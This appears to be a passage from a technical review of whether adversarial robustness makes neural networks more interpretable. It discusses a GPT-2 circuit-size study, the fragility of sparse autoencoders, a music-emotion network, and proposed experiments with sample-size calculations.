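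Elimadi trained six robust versions of different strengths. In four of them, a ten-step attack did little more damage than a one-step attack. Elimadi checked this because a large gap can mean that a model resists only weak attacks. The main comparison uses the most robust of the four. The ten-step attack raised the standard copy's loss by 1.642 and the robust copy's by 0.362. This means the attack divided the typical probability that the model assigned to the correct next token by about 5.2 in the standard copy and 1.4 in the robust one.

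Both copies do the matched task, indirect object identification, almost perfectly. Given a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Anna". It has to detect which name appears twice and choose the other. The model's score is its raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one.

The robust copy's reconstruction error was 2.65% lower, and it remained lower when Elimadi trained three autoencoders for each copy, with no overlap between the two ranges of error. The difference grew to about 12% when all activation vectors were rescaled to the same length, so smaller activations alone do not explain the lower error.

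The robust copy needed 276 of its 1,196 active features to account for 90% of the total attribution to the answer, and the standard copy needed 343 of its 1,612. These shares are similar (23% and 21%), so the robust copy needed fewer features because it had fewer active ones, not because it concentrated its answer in a smaller share of them.

Elimadi confirmed the change without an autoencoder by measuring how much the activations vary in each direction. In the robust copies, the variance was concentrated in fewer directions, and stronger adversarial training generally concentrated it further. This shows that the activations themselves changed, but it weakens the case for the superposition explanation, because activations that vary mainly in a few directions are easier for almost any method to compress, whether or not their features overlap less. Nobody can check the overlap directly in these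 models, although it is possible in Elimadi's toy networks.

### Why the threshold reverses the result

Elimadi ranked the network's 32,491 connections by their estimated effect on the score and built circuits from the top ones. The corrupted inputs were prompts with the two names swapped. The table gives the reported faithfulness of each circuit.

| Connections kept | Standard copy | Robust copy |
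|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | −0.97 | −0.98 |
| 128 | 0.13 | −0.09 |
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 32,491 (all) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The standard copy has the smaller circuit at 70% faithfulness, but at 90% the robust copy needs a quarter as many connections (1,000 against 4,000), and at 95% an eighth as many. The strongest few hundred connections recover more of the behaviour in the standard copy than in the robust one, but recovering the last tenth takes thousands of weak connections in the standard copy and far fewer in the robust one.

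All four robust versions that passed the check showed the advantage at high faithfulness, needing 1,000 or 2,000 connections at 90% and 2,000 at 95%. The advantage also appeared in a second pair trained on different web text, where the robust copy needed 1,000 connections at 90% and the standard copy needed 4,000. At 95%, they needed 2,000 and 8,000. But in that pair the robust copy also had the smaller circuit at 70%, so the standard copy's advantage at low faithfulness is the less reliable of the two findings.

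The size of the robust copy's advantage depends on whether a circuit must only reach 95% faithfulness or must stay above it as connections are added. The robust copy's faithfulness reaches 97% with 2,000 connections, falls to 92% with 4,000 and recovers to 98% with 8,000. The standard copy needs 16,000 connections, which is eight times as many as the robust copy under the first criterion and twice as many under the second.

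The published values also do not seem to match the published formula. With only one to four connections working normally, the network should behave almost exactly like the fully corrupted one, which the formula puts at 0. The negative values may come from a missing subtraction rather than, as Elimadi suggests, from connections that harm the score. Swapping the names roughly reverses the score, so dividing the circuit's score by the clean score without first subtracting the corrupted score would give a value near −1. This would also explain why the value is the same for one, two and four connections.

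If so, a reported 70% corresponds to about 85% on the formula's scale, and a reported 95% to 97–98%. With 512 connections, the standard copy would be at 86% and the robust copy at 80%. The standard copy would then have the smaller circuit at 85%, the lowest level Elimadi accepts as a circuit, but the robust copy would keep its advantage near full faithfulness.

### How far the GPT-2 result reaches

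The experiment comes from a single-author preprint and covers one small model. The circuits come from 200 prompts and one training run per model, and Elimadi did not repeat the analysis on other samples of prompts. The robustness tests used the same kind of embedding attack as the training, so they don't show whether the robust copy withstands changes to actual words.

The robust and standard copies had matching accuracy only on the names task. A second task was to complete a date range with an end year later than the start year. On a scale from −1 to 1, the robust copy scored 0.442 and the standard copy 0.671. The robust copy again had fewer active features (360 against 563), but its weaker performance may explain the difference. The same concern applies weakly to the names task, because two models can both be right 99% of the time and still differ in how much probability they assign to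 the right name.

Nobody asked people to name the features or explain the circuits, and a circuit with 2,000 connections is too large for anyone to take in at once.

Even so, the experiment adds to the image studies, which gave good evidence that people recognise what robust networks respond to but hardly examined how the networks compute their answers. Elimadi measured part of that computation with a score that does not depend on how a picture looks. The result therefore avoids one form of the measurement explanation, in which clear pictures make robust models seem more understandable than they are. It does not show that the main image finding holds in language, because the experiment did not test whether people recognise what the model responds to.

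The effect may also depend on where training applies the perturbation. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that training Llama 2 7B against perturbed embeddings left the structure of its refusal representation largely unchanged, while training against perturbed hidden-layer activations concentrated that representation in fewer directions.

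### Is the measuring tool itself fragile?

The feature counts for GPT-2 depend on sparse autoencoders, which may be easy to manipulate. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) attacked autoencoders trained on three language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers changed or added one token in a short text and measured the overlap between the most active dictionary entries before and after. If 70 of the 100 most active entries stayed on the list, for example, the overlap would be 70%.

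In the main example, which used the larger of two Gemma 2 models, an adversarially chosen token reduced the overlap to between 20% and 30%. When the goal was to imitate an unrelated text, one token nearly doubled the overlap with that text's entries.

To find out whether the language models themselves had changed, Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the models' activations to detect a broad property of the text, such as whether a headline was about business. After the attack, the classifiers missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often. The activations still carried this information, although the autoencoder's representation of them changed greatly.

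That is good evidence that autoencoder readings are less stable than some of the information they are supposed to describe, but it doesn't show that all the changes were errors. The texts were 5 to 30 tokens long, so one token could account for much of the meaning, and a headline can stay about business while almost everything else about it changes.

A milder test avoids some of this problem. Li and colleagues had another language model replace one word with a synonym, with no attempt to mislead the autoencoder. The overlap still fell to between 66% and 73%, but the synonyms never switched on or off the entries the researchers were tracking. Some of the loss may also be legitimate, since an entry that responds to one specific word should stop responding when that word is gone.

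These results do not overturn Elimadi's counts. Both copies of GPT-2 received the same unaltered prompts, and swapping in a synonym could replace 30% of the active entries without changing how many there are. The counts were also steady across the three autoencoders trained for each copy, ranging from 1,556 to 1,634 for the standard copy and from 1,162 to 1,196 for the robust one. The fragility matters more for naming the entries, because a shorter list helps little if a label stops fitting its entry when someone rephrases the sentence.

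A robust language model might have steadier entries, because small changes to its embeddings affect it less. But this benefit is far from certain. Li and colleagues did not test any adversarially trained models, and a synonym may lie well outside the small region around each embedding that adversarial training covers.

### Music with named ingredients

Sound is closer to images than text is, because a recording can change by any small amount. In *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025) used music to test the reverse link, whether interpretability leads to robustness. Their networks rate excerpts of film music on eight emotional qualities, including anger, tenderness and tension. The input is a spectrogram, which records how strong each frequency is over time.

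Hoedt and colleagues' interpretable network first predicts seven properties that musicians had rated, such as melodiousness, dissonance and rhythmic complexity. It then calculates each emotion as a weighted sum of these predictions, so a person can see how much dissonance, for example, contributed to a high rating for tension. They compared it with two standard networks and with adversarially trained versions of both. One of the standard networks also had a layer of seven units, but its training didn't tie those units to musical properties.

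The attack could change each value in the spectrogram by up to 0.001 and took up to 1,000 steps to make the ratings as wrong as possible. Before the attack, every network had an average error of 0.10 or 0.11. The attack raised the error far more in the two standard networks than in the interpretable one, which was about as robust as the adversarially trained networks. The standard network with seven unlabelled units was also vulnerable, so the narrow layer alone does not explain the interpretable network's robustness.

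Both approaches to robustness made the predictions worse by a similar amount. The correlation between predicted and true ratings was 0.73 for the standard network, 0.67 for the interpretable one, and 0.66 to 0.67 for the adversarially trained ones.

The comparison has an important confound. All the networks learned emotions from the same 360 excerpts, but only the interpretable network also learned from 5,000 snippets rated for musical properties. The snippets provided about 14 times as much music as the excerpts and added a second training goal. Either could make a network more robust, even if the extra labels meant nothing to people. A fairer comparison would have used a standard network also trained on the snippets, but with a label that has no human meaning.

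The test set is also small, with only 36 of the 360 excerpts, and the significance tests appear to treat the results for those 36 across ten training runs as 360 separate observations. The difference is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but 36 excerpts of film music are a narrow basis for a claim about audio in general. Listeners could probably hear the perturbations. The music was 32 to 37 decibels louder than they were, and Hoedt and colleagues cite earlier work in which people found perturbations moderately noticeable even when the difference was about 40 decibels.

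Like Ganz and colleagues' image experiments, the study shows a gain in robustness without adversarial examples, but here the interpretability comes from intermediate steps that people can name. Only the last step is transparent, however, because the network that turns a spectrogram into a score for melodiousness is as opaque as any other and could rely on patterns that no musician would recognise.

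Hoedt and colleagues did not examine whether adversarial training made the other networks easier to interpret. The best evidence from audio on that question is still Feather and colleagues' experiment with speech metamers.

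## Which experiments would separate cause from correlation?

All five explanations predict that an ordinary robust image classifier will look more interpretable than a standard one. Their predictions differ for less ordinary networks, such as one that withstands an adversary by relying on a pattern that means nothing to people. The table simplifies each explanation's predictions. "Understanding" is how accurately people predict a network's answers, and "scores" are results on the usual tests, such as how clear or stable a gradient is.

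| Intervention | Direct-cause | Manifold | Superposition | Perturbation-choice | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust training that only a meaningless pattern survives | Understanding improves | Improves, since the pattern varies in the data | Improves if overlap falls | Worsens | Scores rise, understanding does not |
| Robust training that only a recognisable shape survives | Improves | Improves | Improves if overlap falls | Improves | Scores rise about as much as with the pattern |
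| Less overlap, same robustness | No change | No change | Improves | No change | No change |
| More robustness, same overlap | Improves | Improves if off-manifold sensitivity falls | No change | Improves if people ignore the perturbations | Scores rise, understanding does not |
| Stronger and stronger robust training | Improves until no fragile features remain | Improves, then declines | Improves while overlap falls | Improves until people notice the perturbations | Scores rise, understanding stays level |
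| Training against slight bends instead of pixel changes | Improves if bends disrupt the unrecognisable features | Little change | Depends on overlap | Improves | Scores depend on how clean the gradient is |

Some of these predictions are debatable, because few researchers have stated their explanation precisely enough to determine the prediction in every row. The experiments below are new proposals, except where a named study has suggested or carried out part of one.

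### A faint shape and a strong pattern

The planted-cue design (a new proposal) gives a classifier two equally good ways to solve a task, only one of which means anything to people. Each image shows the faint outline of a cup for class A or a star for class B on a plain background. The researchers also add a fixed speckle pattern across the whole image for class A and subtract it for class B. Each cue matches the label in 95% of images, independently of the other, so a classifier that follows either one is 95% accurate. Combining the cues doesn't improve accuracy, because when they disagree, each is right half the time.

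Suppose the outline has a Euclidean length of 2, the speckle a length of 6, and the adversary a limit of 3. Erasing a cup and drawing a star in its place takes a change of length √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8, so the adversary can always do it. The speckle and its reverse are 12 apart, so the adversary can't reach the halfway point. Under attack, a classifier that uses the outline has 0% accuracy, while one that uses the speckle keeps 95%. Adversarial training should therefore keep the classifier using the speckle, without lowering its ordinary accuracy.

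People can still see the outline more easily than the speckle. If the outline covers 600 pixels of a 224-by-224 colour image, it changes each of their colour values by about 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the speckle changes every value in the image by only about 0.015. The perturbation set is deliberately a poor match for human vision, because it allows the adversary to change the outline people see but not the speckle they overlook.

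Researchers would then show people new images in which the outline and the speckle indicate different answers, and ask them to predict each network's answer. Someone who has seen only ordinary examples would probably expect "A" for a cup. If the standard network follows the outline and the robust one follows the speckle, that person would be right about the standard network and wrong about the robust one. This would show that robustness alone does not make features understandable, which would count against the direct-cause explanation as a general rule, though robust training would still have removed a fragile feature.

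It would also count against the last step of the manifold explanation. These images vary in their speckle, so a gradient that shows the speckle is on the data manifold but isn't recognisable. If the usual scores rose anyway, that would support the measurement explanation. A network that follows the speckle should have much the same gradient for every image, so it could score very well on tests of stability. If people understood the robust network better than the standard one, that would count against the perturbation-choice explanation.

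One control is to swap the amplitudes, giving the outline length 6 and the speckle length 2. Adversarial training should then keep the outline, and people should predict the robust network well. But a stronger outline is also easier to see, which could help people for reasons unrelated to the network. A second control avoids this problem by keeping the images the same and changing the adversary. One network is trained against an adversary that can change only the outline, and another against an adversary that can change only the speckle, each by any amount. The two networks would be equally accurate, and each would be completely robust to its own adversary. If people understand one much better than the other, the choice of perturbations must be responsible.

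### Which cue would a standard network use?

The experiment works only if the standard network relies on the outline, because otherwise adversarial training has nothing to change. Making the features equally predictive doesn't guarantee this. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found this in *What shapes feature representations?*, where they trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on artificial images. Each image contained one of ten shapes, in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. To measure what a network represented, they trained a linear classifier to read each property from its activations.

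The networks mainly represented colour when colour and shape predicted the label equally well, and mainly shape when shape and texture did. Untrained networks already showed the same ranking. In some layers of AlexNet, training on colour and shape together made shape harder to decode than before training, although shape predicted the label perfectly.

Ease of learning can also outweigh reliability. In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen gave a small network lists of 32 ones and zeros. Half of each list contained a feature that a single linear layer could extract, and the other half contained a feature that required comparing inputs (an exclusive-or). The harder feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the network favored the easier feature even when that feature matched only 80% of the time.

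Speckle that covers the whole image may be easy in this sense. Researchers could make it harder by placing a separate speckle pattern in each half of the image and letting the label depend on whether the two have the same sign. Each pattern could still be too long for the adversary to reverse. Researchers would also have to balance other properties of the cues, because *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports from similar artificial data that the factors in its title affect what a network represents.

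Finding a cue in a network's activations does not show that the network relies on it. Hermann and Lampinen could read single input values from the activations with about 80% accuracy even when those values belonged to a feature that did not predict the label. They measured reliance on a feature separately, by testing the network on data in which the other feature no longer predicted the label. The planted-cue experiment needs the same test for each cue.

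Participants might also learn during the experiment. If a gradient shows them the speckle clearly, they might learn to spot it and predict the robust network well without having a name for it. Researchers should test people before and after they see explanations, and check beforehand how well they can sort the speckles without help. If people quickly become accurate, the experiment would show that understanding a network doesn't require familiar features, which would weaken the assumption behind several proposed explanations of the link between robustness and understandability.

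### What existing work suggests about planted cues

In the closest existing experiment, Elimadi's adversarially trained toy networks kept strong features and dropped weak ones, but none of the features meant anything to people. Elimadi warns that the results can depend on the ratio of the two amplitudes, so a planted-cue study should try several ratios instead of only 6 to 2.

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) supports the same prediction with theory. It analyses linear regression in which the correct output depends only on core features, while spurious features are correlated with them. It proves that adversarial training can put weight on the spurious features, to an extent that depends on their scale and on the measure of size used to limit the adversary's changes to the input.

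A small example shows why a feature's scale matters. Suppose a core feature always equals half the correct output, and a spurious one equals the correct output plus a small error. A model needs a weight of 2 to use the core feature, so an input change of length ε can move its prediction by 2ε. The spurious feature needs a weight of only about 1, so the same change can move the prediction by only about ε. If the adversary is strong enough, the model does better with the spurious feature, despite the small error.

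Some evidence from photographs also supports the prediction that robust training keeps whatever cue is strong. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) introduces a data set that marks the core and spurious regions of more than a million ImageNet images. In its comparison of 42 pretrained models, adversarially trained ResNets were more sensitive to spurious features than standard ResNets. But a spurious feature is usually a background such as water or grass, which people recognise easily, so the result doesn't show that robust networks rely on meaningless patterns.

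A defender of the direct-cause explanation could reply that natural photographs rarely contain strong patterns that mean nothing to people. That may be true, but the explanation would then be about photographs and pixel-sized perturbations rather than robustness in general.

### Changing overlap without changing robustness

To test the superposition explanation, researchers need a network in which they can change how much the features overlap and people can name those features. Neither the toy networks nor the photograph classifiers studied so far meet both requirements.

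One way to get both (a new proposal) is to build images from 100 nameable ingredients, such as a key, a leaf or a red stripe, with only a few in each image. For each ingredient *i*, researchers can measure the average change in a layer's activations when they add it to an image, and scale that change to length one to get a direction **v**ᵢ. They can then train networks with an extra penalty:

$$L+\lambda\sum_{i\neq j}(\mathbf v_i^{\top}\mathbf v_j)^2 .$$

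A positive λ pushes the directions apart, and a negative λ pushes them together. Reducing overlap may make a network more robust, so the researchers would adjust the strength of adversarial training until accuracy falls at the same rate in all the networks as attacks grow. Matching their accuracy at one attack size is not enough, because two networks could both be 60% accurate against changes of length 1 and differ greatly at length 3.

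If people could name and predict the features better in the network with less overlap, that would support the superposition explanation, which has not been tested this way. If overlap fell and people did no better, the explanation's last step, that less overlap makes features easier to understand, would fail, though overlap could still matter for robustness.

The test of individual neurons needs a control to distinguish better alignment between features and neurons from less overlap between features. Suppose a layer's activations pass through a linear map to the next layer, with no ReLU in between. Researchers can rotate the activations and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights. The network computes the same function, with the same robustness, input gradients and overlaps between features, but each neuron now mixes different features. Any change in how well people predict single neurons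 must come from how the features line up with the neurons.

The reverse experiment compares two networks with the same overlap but different robustness. Such pairs should exist, because Gorton and Lewis found toy networks that were more robust than their amount of superposition would predict. They conjecture that some arrangements of overlapping features are more vulnerable than others. Two networks with the same total overlap may therefore not be a fair match, and researchers should compare the whole matrix of overlaps. A simpler version gives the layer at least as many dimensions as there are ingredients and uses the penalty to keep the ingredients separate in both networks. If robust training still made features easier for people to understand, reduced overlap could not be the reason.

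Researchers could also vary network width. In Bereska and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training reduced the number of effective features in narrow networks and increased it in wide ones. Researchers could therefore make both groups more robust while moving this measure of superposition in opposite directions. If people understood the robust networks better in both groups, it would be hard to attribute the improvement to a fall in superposition. Width also changes much else, so each robust network needs to be compared with a standard network of the same width.

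Bereska and colleagues list several missing experiments. One is to limit superposition through the architecture, for example with softmax linear units (a type of activation function), and then measure robustness. They also suggest training one sparse autoencoder on a standard and a robust network together, because with separate autoencoders it is hard to know whether the robust network's extra features are new or just variants of the standard network's features.

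These experiments are difficult to run as well as to design. Elhage and colleagues stopped exploring adversarial training as a way to reduce superposition because it made their experiments more complicated and resource-intensive. They also predicted that robust models would perform worse because such models would have to represent fewer features. If so, two networks matched on robustness and overlap could still differ in accuracy.

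### Robustness in steps

A study should include several strengths of robust training from each of the three regimes that Srinivas and colleagues found as training got stronger. Comparing one standard network with one robust network can't show whether interpretability rises with robustness, levels off or falls again. The manifold explanation would lose support if people's understanding of the features kept improving after accuracy and on-manifold sensitivity had collapsed. If understanding declined at that point, that would count against the simplest direct-cause account, unless the network had also begun to lose recognisable features.

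Elimadi's GPT-2 study is a good example of matching, because all seven copies shared their starting weights, training text and number of updates. Two of the robust copies also happened to end up almost equally robust, despite different training. The test attack raised their losses by 0.495 and 0.494. The first trained with perturbations of up to 10% of the average embedding length and drew 20% of its loss from attacked text. The second used perturbations of up to 5% and drew half its loss from attacked text.

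Yet at 90% faithfulness, the first needed 2,000 connections and the second 1,000. Of the four copies that passed the robustness check, the three that drew half their loss from attacked text all needed 1,000. If the difference is real, circuit size depends on how a model became robust as well as on how robust it is. But the study tested no sizes between 1,000 and 2,000, and each copy comes from a single training run, so the two circuits could be much closer in size than those numbers. Repeating these two settings with ten runs each would test this with little compute.

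Accuracy is the hardest property to match. Researchers could stop training the standard network early, when it is only as accurate as the robust one. But Bordt and colleagues found that gradients become less aligned with the data as ordinary training proceeds, so stopping early could itself make the standard network look more interpretable. Choosing only robust networks with unusually high accuracy has a similar problem, because whatever made them accurate may also have changed their features.

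*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* found that models with the same ordinary accuracy could differ greatly in accuracy when noise was added to everything except the core regions of the images. It is therefore safer to compare the networks on tasks that both can do equally well, such as the planted-cue task or the names task in the GPT-2 study, and to report their accuracy on harder tasks as well.

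A study should also separate robustness from smoothness, which usually means that the gradient changes little from one input to the next. A linear classifier is perfectly smooth because its gradient is the same everywhere, but it can be very easy to fool. Researchers could train one set of networks with a penalty on changes in the gradient and another with a penalty on the gradient's size, then choose pairs that are equally smooth but unequally robust. If people found the gradients of both networks in a pair equally clear, smoothness would be the more likely cause.

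### How much of the effect goes through one mechanism?

Causal mediation analysis, a method common in epidemiology and the social sciences, divides an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. Let *t* be 1 for robust training and 0 for standard training, and let *M*(*t*) be the overlap between features that results. Let *Y*(*t*, *m*) be the average accuracy with which people would predict a network trained in manner *t* if its overlap were *m*. The total effect of robust training is then

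$$\underbrace{Y(1,M(1))-Y(1,M(0))}_{\text{through overlap}}+\underbrace{Y(1,M(0))-Y(0,M(0))}_{\text{by other routes}} .$$

Suppose people predict standard networks with 80% accuracy and robust ones with 85%. If their accuracy is 83% on robust networks that have as much overlap as standard ones, the difference in overlap accounts for two of the five points, and something else accounts for the other three.

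Researchers could try to train a network robustly while using the overlap penalty to hold its overlap at the level of a standard network. The penalty might have side effects of its own, so a standard network should be trained with a penalty too. Medical researchers can't run the equivalent experiment, because nobody can observe a patient who takes a drug but keeps the blood pressure they would have had without it, so they have to estimate that patient's outcome from assumptions.

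Measuring overlap in many networks and fitting a regression takes less work but is much less reliable, because researchers can randomize only the training method, not the overlap it produces. A network that happens to train well might have both less overlap and clearer features, which would make overlap seem more important than it is.

An intermediate variable also has to be distinct from the outcome. For small changes, off-manifold robustness and on-manifold gradients are the same property, so researchers testing the manifold explanation need a different outcome, such as people's predictions.

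Mediation analysis also suits only three of the five explanations, because only overlap, off-manifold sensitivity and reliance on non-robust features are possible intermediates. The perturbation-choice explanation concerns when robust training helps people, and the planted-cue experiment tests it by changing the perturbation set. The measurement explanation concerns the outcome. If researchers measure the outcome with a biased test, mediation analysis will divide up the biased effect without correcting it.

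### Crossing the factors

Most studies vary only one factor. A crossed design (a new proposal in this form) would test every combination of several factors. It could use three training methods (adversarial training, random noise and a penalty on sensitivity), three perturbation sets (pixel changes, slight bends and recolouring), two architectures and two data sets, which makes 36 combinations.

Each training method can be adapted to each perturbation set. For bends, for example, training can search for the worst bend, use random bends, or penalise the output's sensitivity to bending. If people's understanding of the features depended on the perturbation set and hardly on the method, the results would favour the perturbation-choice explanation. They would favour the manifold explanation if training with pixel changes made features easier to understand and training with slight bends did not.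 If understanding depended strongly on the method at equal robustness, that would mean something specific to a procedure matters.

The experiments should include architecture as a variable because it may change which cues are available to a network. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* found that transformers were more sensitive to spurious features than convolutional networks, so the same robust training could leave the two with different features.

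The experiment needs several measures of interpretability. Feature visualisations and metamers are made by following gradients through input space, so at least one measure should not depend on that kind of search. Researchers could ask people to predict a unit's response from photographs, ask them to predict the network's answers and mistakes, or measure circuits. If robust networks did better only on the gradient-based tests, that would be strong evidence for the measurement explanation, in which robustness improves the tests rather than the features. If people also made better predictions from photographs for robust networks, that would be evidence against it.

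Using the same visualisation settings for every unit could favour either the standard or the robust network. Zimmermann and colleagues found that settings tuned for GoogLeNet did not suit other networks, and that the best settings could differ between two units in the same layer. They therefore chose settings separately for each unit, looking for the most varied set of visualisations that still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph.

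Comparing representations cannot replace these tests. Hermann and Lampinen trained a network to output both an easy and a hard feature, and its representation closely resembled that of a network trained on the easy feature alone. Two networks could therefore score as similar because they share a prominent but uninteresting feature, even if they differ in other features.

### How many answers from people?

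Suppose people predict a standard network's units with 80% accuracy and researchers want to detect a rise to 85% for a robust one. With a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists), each network needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.80\times0.20+0.85\times0.15)}{(0.85-0.80)^2}\approx 900$$

independent responses. The first two numbers come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% power.

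Responses to the same unit are correlated, because some units are easier to judge than others. With *m* responses per unit, the number of responses needed grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where ρ is the share of the variation in responses that comes from differences between units. If the units' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.10, ρ is about 0.07. With thirty responses per unit, the number needed then triples to about 2,700, spread over 91 units. With a standard deviation of 0.15, it rises to about 5,000 responses over 167 units. Each person also answers many questions, which adds a second source of correlation.

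Asking more people about the same units helps only up to a point. With the larger spread, a study needs at least 142 units per network, however many people judge each one. Zimmermann and colleagues used 84. After a pilot in which units varied with a standard deviation of 0.15, they had planned their study to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, the smallest they considered practically relevant. They found no clear advantage for the robust network with photographs, but that result is compatible with a real advantage of five points.

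If about 57% of responses passed quality checks, as in that study, researchers would have to collect about 4,700 to get 2,700 usable ones. Having the same people judge both networks, as Zimmermann and colleagues did in their pilot, would help because differences in ability between people would then largely cancel out.

Crossed designs need even more responses. To find out whether robust training helps five points more with one perturbation set than with another, researchers must compare two differences, which takes twice as many responses per network, from four networks instead of two. Testing people on all 36 combinations would be expensive, so a sensible plan would start with the planted-cue networks, where the explanations' predictions differ most and training takes little compute.

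Testing whether robust training makes features clearer to people requires several training runs per condition, with the run rather than the human response as the unit of comparison. If an experiment compares only one robust network with one standard network, the robust one may have learned unusually clear features by chance. Even 10,000 responses couldn't show whether the difference would persist after retraining.
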